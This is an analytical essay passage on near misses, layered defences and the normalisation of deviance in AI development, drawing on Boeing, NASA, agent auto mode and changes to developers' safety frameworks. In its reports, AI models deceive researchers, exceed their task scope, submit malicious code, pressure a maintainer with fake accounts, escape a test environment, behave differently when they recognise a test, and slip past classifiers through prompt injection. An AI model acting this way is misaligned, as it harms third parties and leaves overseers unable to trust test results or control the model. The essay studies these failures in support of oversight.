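Few people do this arithmetic when they decide whether to carry on, and near misses can mislead their intuition. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

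In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data but told only one about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Because the failure data were the same, Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to how dangerous the situation felt, not to the calculated risk. This resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, but the participants had no schedule to meet and no history of shared decisions. The effect of near misses on individuals and these organisational pressures could both have influenced decisions about the shuttle.

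How people see a near miss also affects the risks they take afterwards. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful.

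When the clerk spotted the extra zeros on a £9,000 refund, the shop lost nothing, so that day counts as another success in a tally of losses. But if clerks catch nine wrong refunds in ten, then in a month with nine catches the shop has probably also paid about one wrong refund without noticing. A catch by the payment tool would be less worrying, because the code will block the same request tomorrow, while a tired clerk might miss it.

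The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an incident in its own tests in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody came to harm, but AISI took the more careful view, treating the incident as serious and looking for its causes.

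### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a valve, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models recognising a test and changing their behaviour as a result. If a model does this, a clean test record may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell tests from real use. When AISI tested two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither attempted sabotage unprompted. AISI did not conclude that they never would, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour.

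The possibility that newer models act differently when they suspect they are being evaluated is hard to dismiss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. This does not show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it acted differently as a result.

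A clean test record is much weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in one real run in 1,000. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 10,000 of them. But if it considered that it might be in a test in 96% of those runs, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, only the other 400 runs would be informative. The model would have a 67% chance of passing them all.

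This is a worst case, and other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal signals of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If the same model behaved perfectly in 43% of tests, it would have a 0.3% chance of passing all 10,000. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer could investigate this by strengthening or weakening a model's belief that it is being tested and comparing how it behaves.

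Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought the situation was unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that can wrongly persuade itself that real people are simulated may also do so outside a test. Assessors should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

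### When experience can justify less caution

Operating experience can still support strong claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers could measure downtime this low because many switches were in service. The record was good evidence but not a guarantee, and a large outage ended it in January 1990.

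Engineers can use a good record as evidence for a new design if they change little at a time and keep each version in service long enough to collect evidence about it. But Littlewood and Strigini note that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a weaker part, and that in some large programs repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

The shop can use the rule of three to help decide when to relax its approval limit. Suppose clerks check 3,000 refunds between £200 and £500 against the returned goods and find no mistakes. The upper bound is one wrong refund in 1,000, so the expected loss is at most 50p per refund. If each check costs £2 in staff time, the shop can reasonably stop checking most of them. It should keep checking a random sample, because fraudsters may change their behaviour once they learn that clerks no longer look at every request. It should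 also return to full checks when the supplier replaces the model.

The calculation works because the shop can afford a wrong refund. It could not tolerate the agent sending its whole customer database to a stranger, and 10,000 requests without such a leak would not rule out a rate of more than one leak a day. The shop therefore needs to limit which records the agent can reach, however good the agent's history is.

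## Evidence that safety norms are eroding in AI

To show that AI companies and their customers are normalising deviance, we need evidence that they once held a standard, departed from it, and accepted the departure because nothing had gone wrong. The evidence so far comes from the products companies sell, the habits of the people who use them, and the safety frameworks developers publish.

### Products that act on untrusted text

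The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI products in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that vendors let a model's output trigger consequential actions even though language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can influence what they read. Because this usually goes well, vendors and their customers relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the essay's central passage and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes losses large enough to make headlines.

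The reasoning is sound, since a record without incidents is little evidence about attackers who have not tried yet. The historical claim is harder to establish. The engineers at NASA and Thiokol departed from their own design, but many AI vendors never promised that text from strangers could not trigger an action. A company that has sold a vulnerable agent from the start may be reckless, but it has not lowered a standard. Barkett and colleagues point out that a new technology has no mature standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. This is a different problem from erosion, and it may be worse, because an auditor has no earlier document to compare with current practice.

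Anthropic relaxed its standard for approving actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to require approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a second model, called a classifier, checks risky actions and blocks those it labels as dangerous.

Making auto mode the default looks like the loss of human oversight that Rehberger describes, but Anthropic did not rely on an absence of past incidents to justify it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several tests, including one in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with OpenAI's own automatic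 reviewer.

Repeating one attack ten times does not give ten independent trials. If only the 72 different attacks are counted, the success rate could still be as high as about 4% by the rule of three. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result does not show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a log of the agent's misbehaviour inside the company. The agent once uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and once tried to alter a live database. Anthropic keeps this log and builds tests from it rather than letting near misses become routine. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of such misbehaviour. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

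The August post compares auto mode with a typical user rather than a careful one. NASA similarly began to judge O-ring damage against earlier flights rather than the design. But comparing with a typical user is the right way to choose between two real safeguards, provided that typical users are in fact inattentive.

### Users who approve without reading

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic describes a "steady accumulation of trust" and concludes that experienced users have switched from checking each step to stepping in when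 something goes wrong.

Some of that trust may be justified, since a more reliable system needs less checking. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The figures for experienced users are weaker evidence than they appear. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study was published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Even 750 sessions without a disaster could not rule out an average of one every 250 sessions, or one every seven weeks at that pace.

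The rise in interruptions, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes as slight, does not show much vigilance about safety either. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. People mostly interrupted to get good results, which they could do while paying little attention to danger.

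A controlled experiment in the August post tests attention more directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

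By the same figures, the testers would have added little to auto mode. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, so 110 would have passed both layers. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall but only 5% of those that the classifier missed, so the two layers tended to miss the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, so developers protecting real projects might do better. Anthropic was also defending a product decision. However, Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post from the competing coding-tool company Cursor. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor, like Anthropic, offers an automatic reviewer as the remedy.

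Approval rates alone would not have shown that safety norms are eroding. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be the right rate if 97% of the requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they still use their judgement when a question seems to need it.

The decline during a session is best explained as fatigue, because it happens within hours and no group reviews the evidence or revises a standard. The users' settings are closer to normalisation. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A saved rule applies in every later session, so in Reason's terms it is a hole that stays open. A quarter of interactive sessions began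 with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. If users were relaxing oversight mainly because agents had earned their trust, they would relax it most where mistakes do the least harm. But complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. The data therefore show that human oversight is weakening, but do not establish how much of the change is a mistake.

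### Four mechanisms inside AI companies

Barkett and colleagues make the broadest case that AI developers are drifting from their safety norms. They compare the developers with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, and look for four mechanisms that the earlier cases share.

One is production pressure, which they trace to competition among a few leading companies and rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as happened at NASA. They cite four works for this, but three were published in 2018 or earlier and so cannot document how today's companies make decisions.

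Another is false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people take this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but they give no example of a developer using a good record as a reason to test less. Anthropic's risk report comes closer to an example, since it cautiously appeals to experience with earlier models.

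As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite the separation of safety teams, product teams and leaders, and the resignations of safety researchers who said their employers had put products first. The resignations might equally mean that leaders heard the concerns and overruled them, which would be a disagreement about priorities rather than structural secrecy.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's certification work on the regulator's behalf, and AI developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks. This lack of independence is real, but "erosion" implies that outside oversight was once stronger, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic".

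The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof". Normalisation would produce the resignations, the revised frameworks and the gap between test results and real use, but organisations learning under difficult conditions might produce them too. The paper accepts that AI developers discuss their risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did, but argues that awareness is probably not enough while the same structures remain. It makes a good case that the conditions for normalisation exist in AI companies, but a much weaker case that normalisation is under way.

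### What developers changed in their own rules

Published safety frameworks offer a firmer test, because they record what a developer promised and when. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, seven of whom had published more than one version, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is a statement that binds a company to a practice, however strongly, from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger or strength, who carries it out, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

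Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding framework. Weakening changes were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, so no single developer accounts for the result.

That 75% excludes 173 commitments that were new in the later version. Including them lowers the share of weakenings to about 48% of all material changes. The additions may not make up for the losses, since a new commitment can be worded as weakly as "may", and a third of them come from a single revision by Meta. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another, and without these mixed cases the 75% falls to 70%. The count also gives every change equal weight, so Microsoft's switch from reviewing its framework every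 six months to every twelve counts as much as Anthropic giving up a promise to pause training.

Zhu's main question was whether outsiders could learn of these changes from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. An account might identify a change and its direction, mention only the general area it falls in, or leave it out.

| Framework | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account |
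|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Deploy it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Announced in the changelog |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI speeding up AI research, with a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as the example | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates" with no number | Partly announced: the post said definitions had been "sharpened" |
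| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures cannot keep up | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | Silent |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Silent |

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes. Zhu's strict standard counts a partly announced change as silent, because a reader would not learn which commitment had changed or in which direction. The lenient standard counts a change as silent only if the account omits it entirely.

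| Type of material change | Number | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. One revision removed a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a test and substituted a general statement about acceptable risk. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71% and 43%.

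Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the rates, because a changelog that describes a whole section in one line will seem to omit more if researchers divide that section into more commitments. When Zhu counted by section, 49% of the changed sections counted as silent under the strict standard and 20% under the lenient one. Nobody has measured other regulated documents in the same way, so it is unclear whether two-thirds is unusually high.

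The study relies heavily on AI coders. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu adjudicated 244 of them individually and later re-examined 249 on which repeat runs had disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was too low, by the usual threshold, to support even tentative conclusions. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, was the only person who checked the results.

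Revising the codes during the re-examination barely changed the strict rate, which went from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes were recoded from silent to partly announced. The finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings is therefore fairly secure, but the lenient silence rate is much less certain.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for the silence. The first is structural secrecy, in which the people who write a changelog know the themes of a revision but not every commitment that changed. This would make changelogs patchy, but it gives no reason for them to omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. The second is decoupling, a term from organisational sociology for a gap between the structure an organisation displays to outsiders and what it does. Decoupling predicts that unfavourable changes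 will be harder to see than favourable ones.

A third of all the changes with an account were only partially announced, which fits structural secrecy. For example, a changelog might report that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without listing the requirements. The difference between weakenings (70%) and strengthenings (52%) under the strict standard fits decoupling better, and Zhu favours that explanation for the difference.

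The evidence for decoupling is modest. Under the lenient standard the difference almost disappears, at 33% against 30%, so developers omitted the two kinds of change about equally often but described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu calculates that chance alone would produce the difference under the strict standard about 2% of the time, but this treats every change as independent, and changes in one revision usually share an author. In a cruder comparison by pair, weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. If the direction of a change made no difference, at least seven pairs would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time. However, the gap in one of the seven was only two percentage points, and some pairs come from the same company.

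Even a real difference would not show that anyone deliberately hid the weakenings. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that changelog writers may be promoting the new measures they worked on. Companies also disclosed some of the most important weakenings. Meta stated in its changelog that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promises to pause unilaterally.

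The study measures what developers tell outsiders, whereas Vaughan's structural secrecy concerns what people inside an organisation fail to learn. A company could have a complete internal list of changes but publish only a vague summary. To find out whether its leaders understood what they had approved, someone would need to see the internal documents or interview the people involved.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

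Some evidence points the other way. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

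The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement at working without human help. The company was also releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more the week before. A company whose safety standards had lost all force would probably have launched it anyway. The burden of proof seems to have rightly stayed with the people who wanted to launch.

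But this decision is consistent with Vaughan's account, since NASA also stopped flights for obvious dangers such as the cracked fuel duct. A model that deceives its developers is also an obvious danger, more like the duct than the O-rings. Stopping it shows that OpenAI still enforces a limit, but not whether the limit has moved or how the company treats milder faults. A series of borderline cases would be better evidence of that than one clear failure.

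Anyone claiming that safety norms are eroding across the industry also has to account for the revisions in Zhu's data that mostly tightened the rules. For example, when Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

### Do revisions follow safety findings or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from the normalisation of deviance by looking at what precedes developers' rule changes. The changes should follow new safety information if developers are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalising deviance. Barkett and colleagues leave this test to future work, and Zhu's coding records how commitments changed but not what prompted each change.

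Whether developers tighten or loosen their safety frameworks is not enough to distinguish normalisation from learning. Barkett and colleagues expect normalisation to make the language more permissive, and learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But developers wrote their first frameworks with little experience, and some early rules may have been stricter than necessary, so learning could lead them to make mostly weakening changes. Learning could not explain a framework that developers loosen after reassuring results but leave unchanged after alarming ones.

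The text of the frameworks provides some evidence that competition matters. Three developers have added clauses that refer to other companies:

- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection.
- Google DeepMind may take into account how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.
- Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model outgrew its security measures. It now commits to delaying development as needed while it believes it has a significant lead.

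These clauses fit Barkett and colleagues' prediction that provisions for competition would become more entrenched. They fit Vaughan's account less well, because the developers adopted them openly and gave a reason. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". A serious argument for such clauses is that one company's pause may do little good if its rivals continue. But the clauses also mean that a competitor's conduct can lower a company's standard without any new evidence that the danger is smaller.

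Regulation is another possible cause, but the proposed test does not account for it. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it adjusted its review cycle "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a review at least every twelve months, and Microsoft adopted that interval in place of its own six-month one. In this case, a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary standard.

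The timing of a revision is weak evidence by itself, because leading developers release models so often that almost any revision will follow a competitor's launch by a few weeks. Researchers could better test for erosion by looking for a finding that bears specifically on each weakened commitment. Dropping a test because a rival doesn't run it is erosion, but dropping it after showing that its results predict nothing is learning. The researchers who match findings to commitments should not know whether each commitment became weaker or stronger, since this could influence which explanation they find.

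Anthropic had both evidence and a commercial reason for relaxing manual approval in auto mode. Its testers had approved most of the dangerous commands, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. Because both reasons favoured the same decision, the decision does not show which mattered more. A finding that made them conflict would be more revealing, for instance if attackers learned to get past the classifier and Anthropic had to choose between restoring manual approval and keeping the extra output.

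## How the two accounts compare

Investigators use Reason's layered-defence model to work back from an accident to the safeguards that failed that day. To study the normalisation of deviance, they start with a standard and trace which departures from it the organisation came to accept over months or years, whether or not an accident followed.

| | Layered-defence model | Normalisation of deviance |
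|---|---|---|
| What an investigator studies | The safeguards between a hazard and harm, and the decisions that weakened them | A group's decisions about what is acceptable |
| Role of time | Holes open and close, and an accident happens when they line up | Each decision becomes a precedent for the next |
| Does anyone break a rule? | Sometimes, but a sensible decision can also leave a hole | The group departs from its own standard, usually with approval |
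| What counts as a warning | A hole in any layer, even if the other layers held | A departure that people have explained away or stopped reporting |
| What it predicts | Adding independent layers makes accidents rarer | Standards loosen while nothing goes wrong |
| What to fix | The holes, and any cause that several layers share | The standard, the burden of proof, and the route by which bad news reaches people who can act |

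The predictions lead to different advice after a quiet year. If the clothing shop goes twelve months without a loss, the layered-defence model alone gives its manager a little more reason to trust the safeguards. Vaughan's account adds that staff are most likely to relax the safeguards during a quiet year, so an auditor should check them more carefully afterwards.

The remedies for the same fault can also differ. Switching the shop's muted fraud alert back on closes a hole in the defences. But if the alert still goes off every day, the staff will probably mute it again, because nobody has dealt with their reason for leaving it muted.

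### The Boeing 737 MAX as a set of missing barriers

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 into the Java Sea in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave MCAS a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

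*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee, reports that several other barriers were missing or weak. An alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. US guidance assumes that pilots will respond to an unexpected activation within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

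The Lion Air aircraft also had a near miss, when the same fault occurred on the flight before it crashed. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain reported some of the warnings but not this remedy. The next day's crew did not know about it, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crash.

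Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, quotes one investigator as saying, "The nine factors have to happen together." This is the strictest form of the layered-defence model. Karmini and Mason, in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, quote a more cautious version, that without one of the nine factors the accident "maybe" would not have happened.

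The cautious version is easier to defend. The official report counts something as a contributing factor if removing it would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so a factor can contribute without being necessary. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed even though it had no known technical faults before its last flight and its crew was therefore not missing a vital entry in the maintenance log. Comparing the two accidents suggests that MCAS and its single sensor were the most important things to fix, whereas a list of nine holes from one accident does not rank them.

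The list also leaves out a cause that several of the holes shared. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required that training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for each aircraft it delivered. The committee found that this goal gave managers a reason to play down MCAS. The goal also contributed to their decision to reject an extra airspeed indicator, which might have led to a training requirement. An investigator who treated the pilots' knowledge and the cockpit instruments as independent layers would have missed this shared cause.

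### The same crashes as gradual erosion

The committee's evidence can also be arranged by date, which makes it look much more like the history of NASA's O-rings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training |
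| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who represents the FAA asks whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS; the design does not change |
| March 2016 | Boeing managers give MCAS more power at low speed, and Boeing does not repeat its failure analysis; hours later the FAA agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| August 2017 | Boeing reports that the sensor alert does not work on most aircraft, and later plans to fix it in 2020 |
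| December 2018 | After the first crash, the FAA estimates that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but lets it keep flying while Boeing works on one |

Barkett and colleagues point out that MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, and that each expansion was assessed as acceptable. They also emphasise delegated certification. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second test result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

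The sensor alert is the clearest case of normalisation. The approved design included a working alert, so there was a written standard. Boeing knew that most of its aircraft did not meet this standard, and one of the employees representing the FAA agreed to delay the fix. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

Much of the rest fits less well. Boeing designed and redesigned MCAS before the MAX carried any passengers, so a record of safe MAX flights could not have been the reason anyone accepted the early decisions. The FAA's decision to keep the fleet flying came after a disaster. The estimate of 15 crashes covered the fleet's whole life, and the FAA expected a fix long before the end of that period, so its decision looks more like a calculated risk than a failure to recognise the danger.

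Vaughan's account also assumes that nobody is hiding the danger, whereas the committee accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing prepared a notice telling airlines about the broken alert but never sent it, and its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would "not allow" a simulator requirement. Those facts support the rival view that people knew what they were doing. Other facts support structural secrecy. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. The test result appeared in at least six internal documents but had not reached Teal.

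People even disagree about whether Boeing broke a rule. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations, which the committee's report treats as proof that the regulations were inadequate. But the committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), from the same month, states that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. An auditor who looked only for violations might therefore have passed the design. Comparing the 2016 version of MCAS with the one Boeing had originally analysed would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the analysis was out of date.

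### How erosion widens every hole

The two accounts fit together if erosion makes the holes grow. Suppose the shop has three independent layers that each miss 5% of fraudulent emails. By the product rule, all three miss one fraudulent email in 8,000. Now suppose that during the Christmas rush the clerks read less, the engineers put off updating the filter, and the person watching the alerts checks them less often. If each layer's miss rate quadruples to 20%, all three miss one fraudulent email in 125, which is 64 times as many.

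| Miss rate of each layer | How often all three miss | Time between losses, at 20 frauds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Once in 8,000 | 400 days |
| 10% | Once in 1,000 | 50 days |
| 15% | Once in 296 | 15 days |
| 20% | Once in 125 | 6 days |

The early stages of decline are hard to notice when the layers are good. When the miss rates have doubled to 10%, losses are eight times as frequent, but the shop still has a 55% chance of getting through a month without one. A month without losses then gives people a reason to relax further. The number of frauds that reach the second layer is a better warning, because it doubles from one a day to two as soon as the first layer's miss rate doubles.

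Annual averages can hide the problem too. Suppose each layer misses 5% of frauds for nine-tenths of the year and 20% during the rush. An assessor who measured each layer over the whole year would find a miss rate of 6.5%, and the product rule would predict a joint failure once in about 3,600 frauds. The layers would actually fail together once in about 1,100, and 88% of the losses would come during the rush. Eckhardt and Lee's result about hard inputs applies to hard weeks in the same way as it does to hard emails.

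It also helps to have a layer that the pressure doesn't affect. If one of the three is a few lines of code that still miss only 5% during the rush, all three layers miss once in 500 times instead of once in 125. Someone could still change the code to speed up payments, so the shop has to control who may change it.

### Drift before harm at an AI developer

The same sequence appears in a review of an AI company's safety case. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen short in tests of these abilities. Six outside reviewers (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) spent about a day a week for three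 months looking for flaws in the argument, and described their work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

The reviewers distinguish two stages on the way to harm. In a "precursor pathway", a model now in use weakens the company's defences. In a "harm-materialisation pathway", a model, perhaps a later one, causes the harm that those defences would have stopped. A misaligned model could start the first stage deliberately, for example by loosening the scoring of a safety test that its successor will have to pass. But they also describe a version that doesn't require bad intentions from anyone.

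In that version, engineers first use AI for low-risk work such as writing documentation or testing small pieces of code. The AI does this well, so they give it harder tasks and check its work less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault or step in. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control. It could happen even if the model were doing its best to help. They rate it "highly plausible" without strong oversight, and rate the plausibility of the deliberate version as low to moderate but rising.

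These ratings are judgements based on what has happened in other industries, because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and do not report any drift there. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research.

Their criticism of the argument is stronger because it does not depend on how likely drift is. Google DeepMind's case assumes that people under the company's normal oversight could not cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. If staff gradually stop checking the model's work, that assumption becomes false even though every test result stays the same. The case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months, but it did not specify what change in oversight would invalidate it sooner.

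The reviewers also give two examples of serious harm that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can do great damage if the ordinary checks let it through.

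### When an extra layer breeds carelessness

So far the two accounts have complemented each other, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about adding a layer. On the layered-defence model, another safeguard should help, or at worst do nothing, whereas on the erosion account it can do harm if people relax because of it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made this argument about proposals to put more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security:

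- **Common-mode error:** an added element can bring in a failure that defeats the others, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the attackers.
- **Social shirking:** each guard makes less effort because others are also on watch.
- **Overcompensation:** an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks.

The risk that a guard force includes someone who would help a thief can be surprisingly large. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a force of 200 has about an 18% chance.

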